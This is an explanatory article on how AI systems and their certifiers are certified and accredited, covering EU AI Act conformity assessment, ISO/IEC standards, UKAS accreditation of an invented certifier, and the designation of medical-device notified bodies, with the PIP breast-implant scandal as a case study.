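# Who should be allowed to certify AI systems, and how auditors get accredited

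## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

Certification is a written statement, from a body independent of both supplier and buyer, that something meets requirements set in advance. Certifiers have long issued these statements for medical devices, lifts, machinery and companies' quality management, and makers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now obtain them too. In some cases the law requires a formal check, though not always by an outsider. Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market or into service. Buyers need a reason to trust a certifier they have never heard of, so accreditation bodies examine certifiers and one another.

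### The basic terms

Certification is a type of conformity assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define this broader term in their joint vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is one that has been stated, for instance in a regulation or a standard, and it may be detailed or general.

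Testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. An engineer who measures how often a CV-screening model rejects equally qualified men and women has tested it, even if nobody has decided what gap is tolerable. An inspector also judges whether the thing meets the requirements, using professional judgement where they are general. An auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the requirements are met. Audits often cover management systems, but they can also cover products and services. Attestation comes last, when somebody reviews the results, decides that they are good enough and issues a statement saying so. According to ISO/IEC, the resulting assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

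The name of an attestation depends on who issues it and what it covers. A supplier's own attestation is a declaration. An independent body's attestation is an accreditation if it concerns the competence of a certifier, laboratory or inspection body, and a certification otherwise.

In certification, independence depends on the assessor's connection to the thing being assessed. First-party assessment is done by whoever makes or supplies it, second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in it, and third-party assessment by someone with neither connection. An outsider is not always a third party. A consultant who carries out internal audits on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, because control matters more than employment. By the same reasoning, so is an outside firm that red-teams a model (attacks it to find weaknesses) under the developer's direction.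 ISO/IEC also class regulators and consumer groups as second parties, because they represent users.

"Evaluation" is a looser term that, in AI, usually means testing a model or a developer's safeguards, and anybody may do it. In *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, Bogen (2025) found that people often use auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. "Audit" and "assurance" typically imply some independence, but the analysis behind them can be nearly identical to what others call evaluation. Bogen recommends that evaluators set the range of acceptable results before they run a test. Without that threshold, an evaluator can report that a model gave dangerous answers in 3% of trials, but nobody can attest that the model passed.

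### What a certificate can cover

Many things can be assessed, including data, designs and claims, but for AI the main candidates are products, services, management systems (the way an organisation runs its processes) and people. The rules certifiers follow depend on what they are certifying. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists ISO/IEC 17065 as the standard for certifiers of products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 as the standard for certifiers of management systems.

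Types of certification differ in their evidence as much as in their rules. An auditor of a management system checks whether the company has a procedure for assessing risks and whether staff follow it, but need not measure any model's error rate. A company with an excellent procedure can still release a poor model. A certificate for a service may cover how a company runs its servers but not the quality of the software on them. Passing an examination in AI auditing provides evidence of a person's knowledge, but none about the systems that person later audits.

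The line between product and process is less clear for software. For years the bodies that check medical devices under EU law expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment. CEN-CENELEC explain that nobody can test software exhaustively, so checks on the finished product give too little assurance. The same reasoning surely applies to machine-learning models. But those bodies assessed the process behind a particular kind of device, and under the stricter procedure they also examined the device's design. A company-wide audit is much weaker evidence about any one product. For third-party assessment of high-risk AI, CEN-CENELEC prefer the product certification standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

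### The chain of trust

The chain begins with whoever writes the requirements. Legislators usually set broad aims, and standards committees fill in the technical detail. A company, charity or trade association can also write its own criteria, known as a private framework, without a mandate from a public authority. ISO/IEC call the organisation responsible for a certification scheme its owner. Their definitions allow a certifier to own the scheme it applies, so one organisation can both write the requirements and certify against them.

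Next, somebody checks the AI system or its maker against those requirements. The maker may do this itself. A certifier that does it must follow its own rules, such as the two standards above and, for audits of AI management systems, the more specialised ISO/IEC 42006.

An accreditation body then checks the certifier and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent for a stated scope of work. Each EU country has a single accreditation body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the German body, describes that body as a sovereign, non-profit public authority. European Accreditation, the association of these bodies, rules out competition between them. Elsewhere the arrangement can be looser. ISO/IEC accept that an accreditation body may get its authority from contracts or from acceptance in the market, and the United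 States has several accreditation bodies that compete.

Other accreditation bodies check the accreditation body. Teams of peers examine it against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and in Europe they must do so at least every four years. According to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2022), European peers carried out 25 evaluations in 2021, spent 1,764 working days on them and recorded 239 failures to meet the rules. That is almost ten per evaluation, although the category had recently been merged with a milder one called "concerns". The figures suggest that peers examine one another closely, but they don't measure whether the certifiers these bodies accredit reached correct verdicts.

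Recognition across borders also depends on peer evaluation. On 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced the two that had run the worldwide system. IAF, one of the outgoing organisations, announced the change in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first members. No higher body examines them, so they evaluate one another. Everyone above the certifier assesses organisations, so nobody issues a second verdict on the AI system. In the EU, public authorities provide a separate backstop because they can check a product on the market regardless of its paperwork.

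### Four kinds of permission

Accreditation is one of several official-sounding permissions that an AI auditor might hold.

| Permission | Who grants it | Who receives it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | A certifier, laboratory or inspection body | Competence and impartiality for a stated scope of work |
| Notification | The notifying authority of an EU country | A certifier or other assessment body | Authority to carry out checks that a particular EU law requires |
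| Government licence | A ministry, regulator or licensing board | A person or an organisation | Legal permission for an activity that is otherwise forbidden |
| Professional qualification | A professional or examining body | A person | Knowledge or experience |

Accreditation and notification are easy to confuse because notification is usually based on accreditation. In September 2022 the European Commission counted 2,507 notifications, 83% of them based on accreditation. For the other 420, national authorities had relied on other evidence of competence. An accredited certifier still has no power under an EU product law until its government notifies it under that law, which makes it a "notified body". Britain has a similar step for its own market. The Secretary of State for Business and Trade publishes the appointments of "approved bodies" and the scope of their work, according to the UK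 government's *Guidelines on the appointment of UK conformity assessment bodies*.

A licence is different from a qualification. In the US, for example, an accountant earns a qualification by passing a national examination, but then needs a licence from a state board to practise as a certified public accountant. Neither establishes that the accountant can test a machine-learning model.

### Harmonised standards, the presumption of conformity and CE marking

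EU product laws mostly set "essential requirements", which specify the result a product must achieve but not the technical means of achieving it. Harmonised standards provide one such means. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and manufacturers can choose whether to use them. In *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission stresses that a harmonised standard never replaces the legal requirement. A manufacturer who follows one must still identify the product's risks and check whether the standard covers them all.

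Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and notified bodies must start from the assumption that a product built to it meets the matching legal requirements. This presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and a manufacturer who lists a standard without applying it does not benefit. Following an ISO standard does not create the presumption, even if the European standard is based on it, because only the European version cited in the Journal counts. The Commission may refuse to cite a standard or cite it with restrictions, and a member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard at any time after its adoption.

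CE marking is the manufacturer's claim that the product meets every EU law that requires the mark. The European Commission calls it a "key indicator (but not proof)" of compliance. According to the European Union's *CE marking* page for businesses, no central EU body grants the mark; the manufacturer carries out or commissions the required assessment, signs a declaration and applies the mark. A four-digit number beside the letters identifies a notified body. The page requires the number whenever a notified body takes part, but the Blue Guide specifies that it appears only if that body was involved at the production stage. A CE mark without a number can therefore appear on a product whose design a notified body examined, or on one that no outside body has assessed.

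### An example: four documents for one hiring system

Suppose the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems already apply, and a hospital group wants software to rank applicants for nursing jobs. The vendor's sales team sends it four documents.

The vendor alone issues the EU declaration of conformity. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the Act puts employment systems through internal control, a procedure that doesn't involve a notified body. According to NIST, the US standards institute, declarations for CE-marked products name the manufacturer, the laws and standards it claims to meet, and any notified body. They also include a signature and a statement of sole responsibility. From the declaration, the hospital learns that the vendor has accepted legal responsibility for the claim and that authorities can ask for the technical file, but not whether anyone outside the company has tested the software.

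A certifier vouches for the second document, a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. If the certificate carries an accreditation body's mark, that body vouches for the certifier's competence, provided the work falls within the accredited scope. The certificate is evidence that the vendor has an organised way of handling AI risks in the parts of the business it covers. It does not cover whether the ranking model is accurate or treats older nurses fairly.

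The third document, a SOC 2 report, is an accounting firm's opinion on the vendor's controls over security and, if the vendor chose to include them, over matters such as availability, confidentiality and privacy. The firm can issue the report because it holds a professional licence, and no accreditation body has to be involved. The report may be long and candid, and a hospital about to hand over thousands of CVs has good reason to read it. But it covers how the vendor runs and protects its systems, and a vendor that keeps every application secure could still rank the applicants badly.

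The badge is the hardest to judge. Whoever wrote the private framework vouches for the badge and may also have awarded it, either after months of testing or after a questionnaire and a fee. The badge has no legal force under the AI Act. The European Union warns manufacturers generally that "voluntary certificates" are not valid for CE marking and that some organisations issue them without testing the product. But the badge is the only one of the four that might be based on an outsider's direct test of the rankings for bias. To judge it, the hospital would have to ask for the criteria, the results, the software version and the name of whoever ran the test.

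## How does a certifier get accredited?

An accreditation body's mark on a certificate means that assessors have read the certifier's procedures, visited its office and watched some of its auditors at work. For example, Calder Certification, an invented firm with one office in Leeds and six auditors, wants to certify the systems that companies use to manage AI. It could sell certificates without accreditation, but its customers want ones that buyers abroad will accept.

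### From application to accreditation

Calder applies to the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government has appointed as the country's only national accreditation body. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) sets out the procedure.

Calder first decides its scope, the list of activities it wants UKAS to accredit it for. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, requires a certifier's scope to state the type of certification, the schemes and standards it uses and, where relevant, the industries it covers. A narrow scope takes less time to assess, but Calder may claim accreditation only for the activities in it. If UKAS has never accredited anyone for a particular standard, it may have to set up a development project first, which is likely to cost the applicant more and take longer.

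Calder sends UKAS its forms, proof of its legal status, a signed agreement and its quality manual, and pays the application fee. UKAS then picks a team, normally one of its own employees as lead assessor and one or more technical specialists. Calder learns their names and affiliations in advance and has ten working days to object, for example because one of them used to work for a competitor. Calder can also pay for an informal pre-assessment visit. According to UKAS, applicants who have little experience of accreditation and skip this visit are often under-prepared, including some who have paid a consultant for help.

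The assessors first review documents, including Calder's manual, training records, internal audit plans and criteria for judging auditors' competence. For AI management systems, they also need to check the firm against the extra requirements of ISO/IEC 42006. At the Leeds office, they interview staff and compare the firm's records with its written procedures. They might open one client's file and ask who decided that the auditor knew enough about machine learning.

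Next, the assessors watch Calder audit real clients. Calder gives UKAS a list of its forthcoming audits, and UKAS chooses from it. Before UKAS accredits a certifier of management systems, its assessors normally watch at least two audits: a "stage one", which checks whether the client is ready, and a "stage two", which is the full examination. Together, the audits they watch must cover at least a quarter of the scopes the certifier has applied for.

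Suppose the stage two client makes software that reads chest X-rays. The UKAS assessor attends from the opening meeting to the closing one and can see every document Calder's auditor sees, but takes no part. If the auditor fails to notice that nobody approved a new set of training images, the assessor tells Calder's team afterwards, without the client present. The assessor speaks up at once only if there is an immediate risk to health or safety.

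This step requires Calder to find clients before it is accredited. If a law or contract reserves the work for accredited bodies, UKAS may have no real audit to watch. It can then use other techniques, such as technical interviews, and watch the first real audit after granting accreditation.

The assessors record each breach of the requirements as a mandatory finding. Calder has up to three months to work out the cause of each one, check how far the problem extends and send evidence that it has fixed the problem. A UKAS employee who took no part in the assessment makes a provisional decision while Calder is still making corrections, and a final decision once the assessors have closed every mandatory finding. Accreditation starts on the date of the final decision.

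UKAS's *Accreditation costs* gives estimates at 2026–27 prices for a small certifier with one site. Its second example covers a larger firm with two offices abroad.

| Stage | Small certifier | Larger certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application | £1,796 | £1,796 |
| Optional pre-assessment | £2,646 | £5,292 |
| Initial assessment | £11,437.50 | £35,337 |
| Each of three surveillance years | £10,218.75 | £24,450.50 |
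| Reassessment year | £12,186.25 | £26,418 |

Without the pre-assessment, the small firm pays about £56,000 from application to the end of its first reassessment, and the larger one about £137,000, both excluding VAT. The larger firm's total is too low because it includes only one of the two foreign offices and leaves out flights and expenses abroad. Both totals would also be higher if UKAS had to hire outside specialists at more than £650 a day, as it may for AI. Ireland's national accreditation body, INAB (2025), charges €3,324.30 for a new application and the first document review, and bills assessment separately at a daily rate.

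### Keeping accreditation and losing it

UKAS returns after six months and then every year. A small certifier can normally expect one witnessed audit a year. In the fourth year the assessors fully reassess the certifier, and they must cover every technical activity in its scope at least once per cycle. Other accreditation bodies use different schedules, but ISO/IEC allow a cycle of at most five years and normally no more than two years between visits. If Calder wants to add another kind of certificate during the cycle, it applies for an extension, which normally requires another office assessment and at least one more witnessed audit.

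Suppose a whistle-blower reports that Calder has been issuing certificates after audits much shorter than its own rules require. UKAS can visit unannounced. If it confirms the problem, it can suspend all or part of the accreditation, normally for no more than three months. Calder may comment first, and someone outside the assessment team must approve the suspension. During the suspension, Calder must stop presenting the affected work as accredited and promptly tell its customers about the suspension and its consequences. UKAS may also make it recall accredited certificates.

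Withdrawal is permanent unless Calder wins an appeal. UKAS must start the withdrawal process if there is evidence of fraud or deliberate concealment. If Calder tries to resign first, UKAS may refuse the resignation and impose a sanction instead.

### What each standard demands

ISO/IEC 17011 applies to accreditation bodies such as UKAS, and the other standards in the table apply to the bodies they accredit. All of these standards require impartiality, competent staff and proper records, but their technical requirements vary with the type of work.

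| Standard | Who must meet it | Main technical demands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assessors who know the field; a mix of document review, visits and witnessing; regular reassessment |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspectors with sound professional judgement; suitable methods and equipment; a stated type of independence |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditors who understand the client's business; a two-stage first audit, then regular surveillance |
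| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of people | Fair and valid examinations of a defined set of skills |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Validated methods; traceable measurements; checks against other laboratories' results |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Evidence that a claim is true (verification) or plausible for a future use (validation) |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluation of the product, process or service against the rules of a defined scheme |

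An AI company might deal with several of these bodies. A laboratory that measures how often a model misreads X-rays would follow ISO/IEC 17025, while a firm that checks the company's published claim about last year's error rate would be doing verification under ISO/IEC 17029. Neither job would qualify the laboratory or the firm to certify the company's management system.

Two of the standards changed in 2026. European Accreditation reports that the new ISO/IEC 17020 replaces three types of independence for inspection bodies with two, "Type A" and "Type non-A". The revised ISO/IEC 17024 adds requirements on the use of AI in certifying people. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) explains that outside firms assessing American defence contractors under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme must meet ISO/IEC 17020.

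### The impartiality rules

ISO/IEC define impartiality as the "presence of objectivity", which means that conflicts of interest either do not exist or have been resolved so that they do no harm. An accreditation body must keep looking for risks to its impartiality in its ownership, finances, contracts and staff relationships, reduce them and record what remains. Its top managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't and can't be reduced further, the body must not grant accreditation. The body must also give interested parties a say, without letting any one group dominate.

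Certifiers work under similar rules, and many set up a committee to safeguard impartiality. UKAS observes at least one meeting of any such committee in each four-year cycle.

Some conflicts are too serious to manage. A firm that writes a company's procedure for assessing AI risks and then audits that procedure is checking its own work. IAS (2023), an American accreditation body, therefore bars certifiers of management systems, and every organisation they control, from offering management system consultancy to anyone. Under such a rule, Calder could not sell this advice even through a subsidiary. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also covers individuals. If Calder hires a consultant who has just helped the X-ray company write its procedures, it should normally keep her off that client's certification for at least two years.

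Similarly, accreditation bodies may not advise certifiers or sell certification, testing or inspection themselves. But ISO/IEC allow an accreditation body to be linked to a separate organisation that does these things, provided that the two have different top managers, different decision-makers and clearly different names and logos, and that effective safeguards prevent any influence on accreditation.

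Assessing can come close to advising. An assessor may point out a weakness but is not allowed to recommend a specific solution. UKAS even lets its assessors write the agreed correction into the certifier's report form, as long as the certifier proposed it.

The rules also separate the assessor from the person who decides. Calder's auditor recommends a certificate, and a colleague who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue it. UKAS does the same when it grants or renews accreditation. An auditor who has spent three days with friendly, anxious managers may find it hard to fail them, and a colleague who has never met them should find it easier. But the colleague works mainly from the auditor's file and may never learn what the auditor failed to notice. ISO/IEC don't require a separate decision for routine surveillance between full assessments, and UKAS's lead assessor can confirm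 the accreditation alone. Even with the separation, clients still pay Calder and Calder still pays UKAS.

### One national body or several competitors

Calder had only one national accreditation body to apply to. Each EU country also has just one, because *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires it. The Regulation covers voluntary certificates as well as those that product laws require, on the reasoning that the quality of a certificate matters equally in both cases.

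The national body need not be a government department. If it isn't, the state must formally recognise it and entrust it with accreditation as a public authority activity, according to the Regulation's text on EUR-Lex (2021), the EU's legal database. The body must be run not for profit and may not offer services that certifiers provide. LASA's *The European System of Accreditation*, a Lithuanian government summary, explains that the Regulation also bans national bodies from competing with each other.

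A certifier must normally apply to the accreditation body in its own country. It may apply abroad if its country has no accreditation body, if the national body does not cover the activity in question, or if that body has not passed peer evaluation. The second exception could matter for AI, because a certifier can apply abroad if its national body does not yet offer accreditation in this new field.

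No single body has this monopoly in the United States. ANAB, which belongs to the private American National Standards Institute, competes with IAS to accredit certifiers of management systems. Both assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, but ANAB uses a five-year cycle with office visits and witnessed audits every year, while IAS uses a four-year cycle. A certifier that finds one of them slow or expensive can try the other. The best argument for the European monopoly is that a certifier can also choose whichever body it expects to be more lenient. Shared standards limit this risk, but they leave much to the assessors' judgement.

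Accreditation bodies also differ in how open they are about applications. UKAS does not disclose which firms have applied, so a former client with a complaint about Calder might not know that it was seeking accreditation. ANAB publishes a list of applicants for management systems accreditation and invites comments, so former clients can raise complaints before it decides. It promises to answer every comment that arrives within 30 days of the application.

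### Recognition across borders

A buyer in Japan has little reason to know what UKAS is. Recognition arrangements based on peer evaluation are meant to help such buyers trust accreditations from bodies they don't know. Regional associations organise many of the evaluations. European Accreditation, formally the European co-operation for Accreditation, does so in Europe, and APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC* describes APAC as the recognised association for the Asia Pacific region. Regulation 765/2008 requires authorities in EU countries to accept the accreditation certificates of any national body that has passed peer evaluation, along with certificates from the certifiers it accredits.

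Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over the worldwide arrangements from two organisations in January 2026. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) had dealt mainly with laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) mainly with certifiers. In almost every country, the same accreditation body handled both kinds of work. The two organisations decided to merge in October 2019, according to ENAC. Global ACI now has its own recognition arrangement, and *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, published by the international bureau of weights and measures (BIPM), lists biobanks and producers of reference materials among the bodies the arrangement covers, alongside laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. Older rulebooks, including those of UKAS and IAS, still refer to IAF documents.

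Accreditation bodies have always been recognized for specific activities. IAF (2023) described five levels in its recognition arrangement. The first required every accreditation body to meet ISO/IEC 17011. The second specified an activity, such as product certification, and the third specified the standard for that activity, such as ISO/IEC 17065. The last two covered narrower requirements, such as the particular standard against which a certifier audits its clients. An accreditation body could therefore be recognized for accrediting certifiers of management systems in general, but not for every management system standard. Signatories treated certificates within the same main scope as "equally reliable".

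UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", but EU law limits that acceptance. In May 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case brought by Analisi G. Caracciolo, a Sicilian laboratory accredited by an American body. The court held that a member state may not let other bodies do the work of its single national accreditation body, even if a mutual recognition agreement shows that they are equally qualified. A foreign accreditation certificate may therefore satisfy a private buyer without meeting a legal requirement.

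### What accreditation leaves untested

At the end of each visit, UKAS assessors must warn the certifier that undetected faults may remain, because "the assessment is a sampling exercise". The sample can be small. For a certifier of Calder's size, the published estimate for the initial assessment is eight and a half days of assessors' time, including paperwork and two witnessed audits. Calder also knows which audits the assessors will attend, so it will probably prepare for them carefully.

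The assessors judge Calder's competence at applying a standard, not whether companies that meet the standard build safer AI. ISO/IEC require accreditation bodies to have a procedure for deciding whether a scheme or standard is suitable for accreditation, which may exclude criteria too vague to audit. But clear criteria can still fail to test how an AI system behaves. If a scheme required every developer to keep a written policy on bias, a competent auditor could reliably check for the policy, but nobody could tell from the certificate whether the developer's models were biased.

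The accreditation body publishes the scope of a certifier's accreditation and any suspension or withdrawal, but generally keeps the rest of what the assessors found confidential. Buyers therefore can't tell a certifier that passed with no findings from one that had to correct twenty.

Laboratories are the easiest place to study whether accredited bodies do better work, because an organiser can send the same sample to many of them and compare the answers. In *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test*, Thompson, Mathieson and colleagues (2009) used this method for food testing. They randomly picked fifty combinations of substance and test material from a testing scheme's 2006 reports, then compared results from methods that the laboratories described as accredited with results from the others. This design can show a difference between the groups but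 not its cause, because better laboratories may be more likely to seek accreditation.

The Australian Department of Health's *Performance Monitoring of EQA for Laboratory Performance* examined whether regular tests of this kind could identify a poorly performing laboratory before its next accreditation assessment, which might be three years away. It concluded that such monitoring was feasible, but did not settle how closely the laboratories with poor test results matched those the accreditation body had marked for extra attention.

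Both studies concern laboratories, and it would be hard to repeat them with certifiers like Calder because nobody can send the same company to forty auditors along with an agreed list of its faults. An AI model is much easier to copy, so an organiser could plant known faults in one, give it to several testing firms and count how many each firm finds. The results would be little help in judging auditors who examine only how a company is run.

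## How are certifiers of medical devices and machinery chosen?

To approve a heart valve or a robot's emergency stop for the EU market, Calder would have to become a notified body, which takes more than accreditation. For machinery, an accreditation certificate would normally be the main evidence that it was qualified. The certificate counts for much less for medical devices, where experts from the European Commission and other countries help examine the applicant. The medical device procedure is stricter largely because a French factory filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

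### Applying to assess medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) has applied since May 2021 to medical devices other than tests on samples such as blood, which have their own regulation. A notified body must be established in an EU country or in a country with a relevant EU agreement. Calder, which is in Leeds, would therefore have to set up a company in, say, Dublin.

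The Dublin company applies to Ireland's notifying authority. Its application lists the types of device and the kinds of assessment it wants to take on, and includes evidence that it meets Annex VII of the Regulation, which covers a notified body's independence, staff and working methods. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the authority writes a preliminary report and the Commission then appoints a joint assessment team. The team normally consists of a Commission representative, who coordinates it, and two experts from countries other than Ireland.

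| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | National authority | 30 days |
| Appoint the joint assessment team | Commission | 14 days after the preliminary report |
| Review the documents | Joint team | 90 days |
| Visit the applicant and settle the corrections | National authority and joint team | No fixed limit |
| Give a final opinion | Joint team | 21 days |
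| Recommend for or against | Medical Device Coordination Group | 42 days |
| Object to the notification | Any member state or the Commission | 28 days |
| Publish the notification if nobody objects | Commission | 42 days after receiving it |

If everybody takes the full time allowed, these limits add up to almost eight months, not counting the preliminary report, the visit and the corrections.

The Irish authority leads the visit and the joint team takes part. They can also inspect a subsidiary or subcontractor outside the EU if it will do some of the work. The authority then lists every failure to meet Annex VII. Calder must give the root cause of each failure and a date for fixing it, and the joint team can ask for changes to this plan. If the team and the authority still disagree about Calder, the final report must record the disagreement.

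The outside experts cannot veto a designation. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national authorities and chaired by the Commission, makes a recommendation, and Ireland must justify any decision not to follow it. If other countries object and Ireland still confirms the designation after hearing them, the Commission must publish it. But an applicant can no longer deal only with its own government, which may want a local certifier for its manufacturers or may lack the experts to question one.

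Each body is designated to assess only certain types of device. The Commission maintains a list of codes for types of device, and each notification specifies which codes the body holds. A body with codes only for hip implants can't accept an application for diagnostic software. To add a code, it must go through the assessment procedure again, including review by the joint team.

### Who may do the work

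Annex VII is much more specific about staff qualifications than the general accreditation standards are. Someone who reviews a device's technical file needs a degree or equivalent qualification in a relevant subject, such as medicine or engineering, and four years' experience with healthcare products or in related work. For two of those years, the reviewer must have designed, made, tested or used the device or technology under review, or worked on the science behind it. Auditors who inspect a manufacturer's quality system also need four years' experience, but two of those years must be in quality management.

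The notified body must also have clinical experts permanently available who can challenge the manufacturer's evidence and judge the opinions of any outside specialists the body consults. A reviewer without clinical training might confirm that a trial took place but miss that it excluded the patients most likely to be harmed.

A notified body can hire outside help for parts of an assessment, but it may not subcontract a whole product review or quality audit. Its own employees must make the final decision on each certificate, set the criteria for qualifying assessors, and decide who meets them. These limits make it hard for a well-known firm with few experts to win a designation and then pass the work to others.

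The rules on independence are stricter than those Calder already follows. If a new employee has worked for a manufacturer or advised it on devices, the notified body must keep that person off the manufacturer's assessments for three years. ISO/IEC 17021-1 normally requires two years for consultants. The body may not have links to any organisation that sells advice on devices. Top managers must publish declarations of interest, and neither their pay nor the assessors' may depend on the results of assessments.

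Other rules discourage manufacturers from shopping around for a lenient assessment. A manufacturer may choose its notified body but can't apply to two at once for the same assessment. It must disclose any earlier application that was refused or that it withdrew before a decision. Notified bodies also report refusals and withdrawals to one another through a shared database. Their advertising may not imply that they are quicker, easier or less strict than their competitors.

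### Why an accreditation certificate is not enough

If an applicant submits an accreditation certificate, the authority must consider it, but only for the first two parts of Annex VII, which cover organisation and quality management. The certificate does not establish whether the firm has the right staff or a sound way of judging clinical evidence. Even for the first two parts, the authority can ask for the underlying documents.

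This limit makes sense because the accreditation standards cover every industry. An accreditation body can confirm that a certifier has a procedure for choosing competent reviewers without judging whether a particular cardiologist would notice a badly designed trial. Its foreign peers also don't take part in assessing each application, whereas the joint team does.

The authority keeps monitoring a notified body after designating it. It audits the body on site at least once a year and can make unannounced visits. It watches the body's staff inspect a manufacturer, much as UKAS watches Calder's auditors. It also reviews a sample of finished assessments to check whether the manufacturer's evidence supported the body's conclusions. The sample must reflect the types and risks of the devices the body has certified, and the authority uses incident reports to help decide what to examine.

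The authorities themselves undergo peer review every third year. If a notified body falls short, its authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can step in if the authority does nothing. After a withdrawal, certificates can remain valid for nine months if the national regulator confirms that the devices raise no safety issue and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Without this grace period, hospitals could lose sound devices because of a certifier's failings.

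### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants across Europe and beyond. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, was its notified body. Under the 1993 directive then in force, TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and the design of its implants. Between 1998 and 2008 its auditors visited PIP eight times, always on dates the company knew in advance. They did not inspect its business records or have any implants tested. The design file described an approved silicone gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with industrial silicone gel and hid this from the auditors.

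Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008. She had them removed after French authorities established in 2010 that PIP had used industrial silicone, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, she argued that if TÜV had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes, it would have seen that the company was not using an approved silicone.

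The Commission responded to the scandal in September 2013, while the courts were still hearing claims. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) tightened the designation and supervision of notified bodies and introduced joint assessments with experts from the Commission and other countries. In a separate Recommendation, reproduced by Lexaris, the Commission advised notified bodies on how to carry out unannounced audits, explaining that they had no established practice for them. The Recommendation was not binding, but the 2017 Regulation made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years for each manufacturer whose quality system a notified body assesses. Notified bodies must now also check samples of finished devices against the technical file.

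In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Schmitt's case that a notified body had no general duty under the old directive to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. The law firm Bristows notes that the court allowed notified bodies some discretion in how they worked but required them to act "with all due diligence". If there was evidence that a device might not comply, a notified body had to take all necessary steps to make sure the manufacturer met the directive.

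A certifier therefore had to act on evidence of fraud, but had no general duty to look where it was likely to find any. The ruling also left compensation to national law, and the national courts disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, an appeal court had cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found TÜV negligent in 2021.

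Better-qualified auditors might also have missed the fraud at PIP. The company's documents described an acceptable implant, and an expert who read them and visited on the agreed day could also have approved it. An auditor would have been more likely to find the fraud by comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold, or by cutting open an implant. The joint assessments introduced in 2013 improved the selection of notified bodies, but the duties to visit unannounced and check samples address the failure at PIP more directly.

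### What strictness cost

The stricter designation rules reduced the supply of certifiers. More than 50 bodies had worked under the old directives, but only about 20 had the new designation when the Regulation took effect in May 2021. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls the initial number "very low" and links it to bottlenecks in certification. By December 2025 the number of designated bodies had reached 51, with another 19 designations under the separate regulation for tests on samples.

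Notified bodies were in short supply. Manufacturers also had to provide stronger clinical evidence, even for devices they had sold for years, and many were not ready. The EU feared that essential devices would disappear from the market, so it repeatedly extended the deadline for older devices. The current deadlines are the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

Certification has often taken more than a year, and the Commission found that manufacturers could not predict the timing well. Each notified body sets its own fees and must publish its standard rates, but a small company can't tell from an hourly rate how many hours it will have to pay for. Rules that entered into force in May 2026 should lead to better information. BSI's *Annex VII* (2026), a timeline from a notified body, shows that the requirements on quotations and timelines apply from 25 February 2027. Those on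 monitoring the duration and cost of assessments apply three months later, and an annual report of performance indicators is due on 30 April 2028.

The Commission's evaluation of the 2017 rules found that they had made devices safer and the system more transparent, but at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs". It also found that slow designation of notified bodies had limited certification capacity, and that authorities and notified bodies still applied the rules differently. This inconsistency weakens the case for joint assessment, which was supposed to make national practice more uniform.

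In December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax many of the rules:

- Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would review them periodically instead, according to the risk of the device.
- Notified bodies would examine fewer technical files for low-to-medium and medium-to-high risk devices, and could replace visits with remote audits.
- Where there were no safety issues, they would carry out routine audits only every two years.
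- They would make unannounced visits only "for cause", that is, in response to a particular concern.
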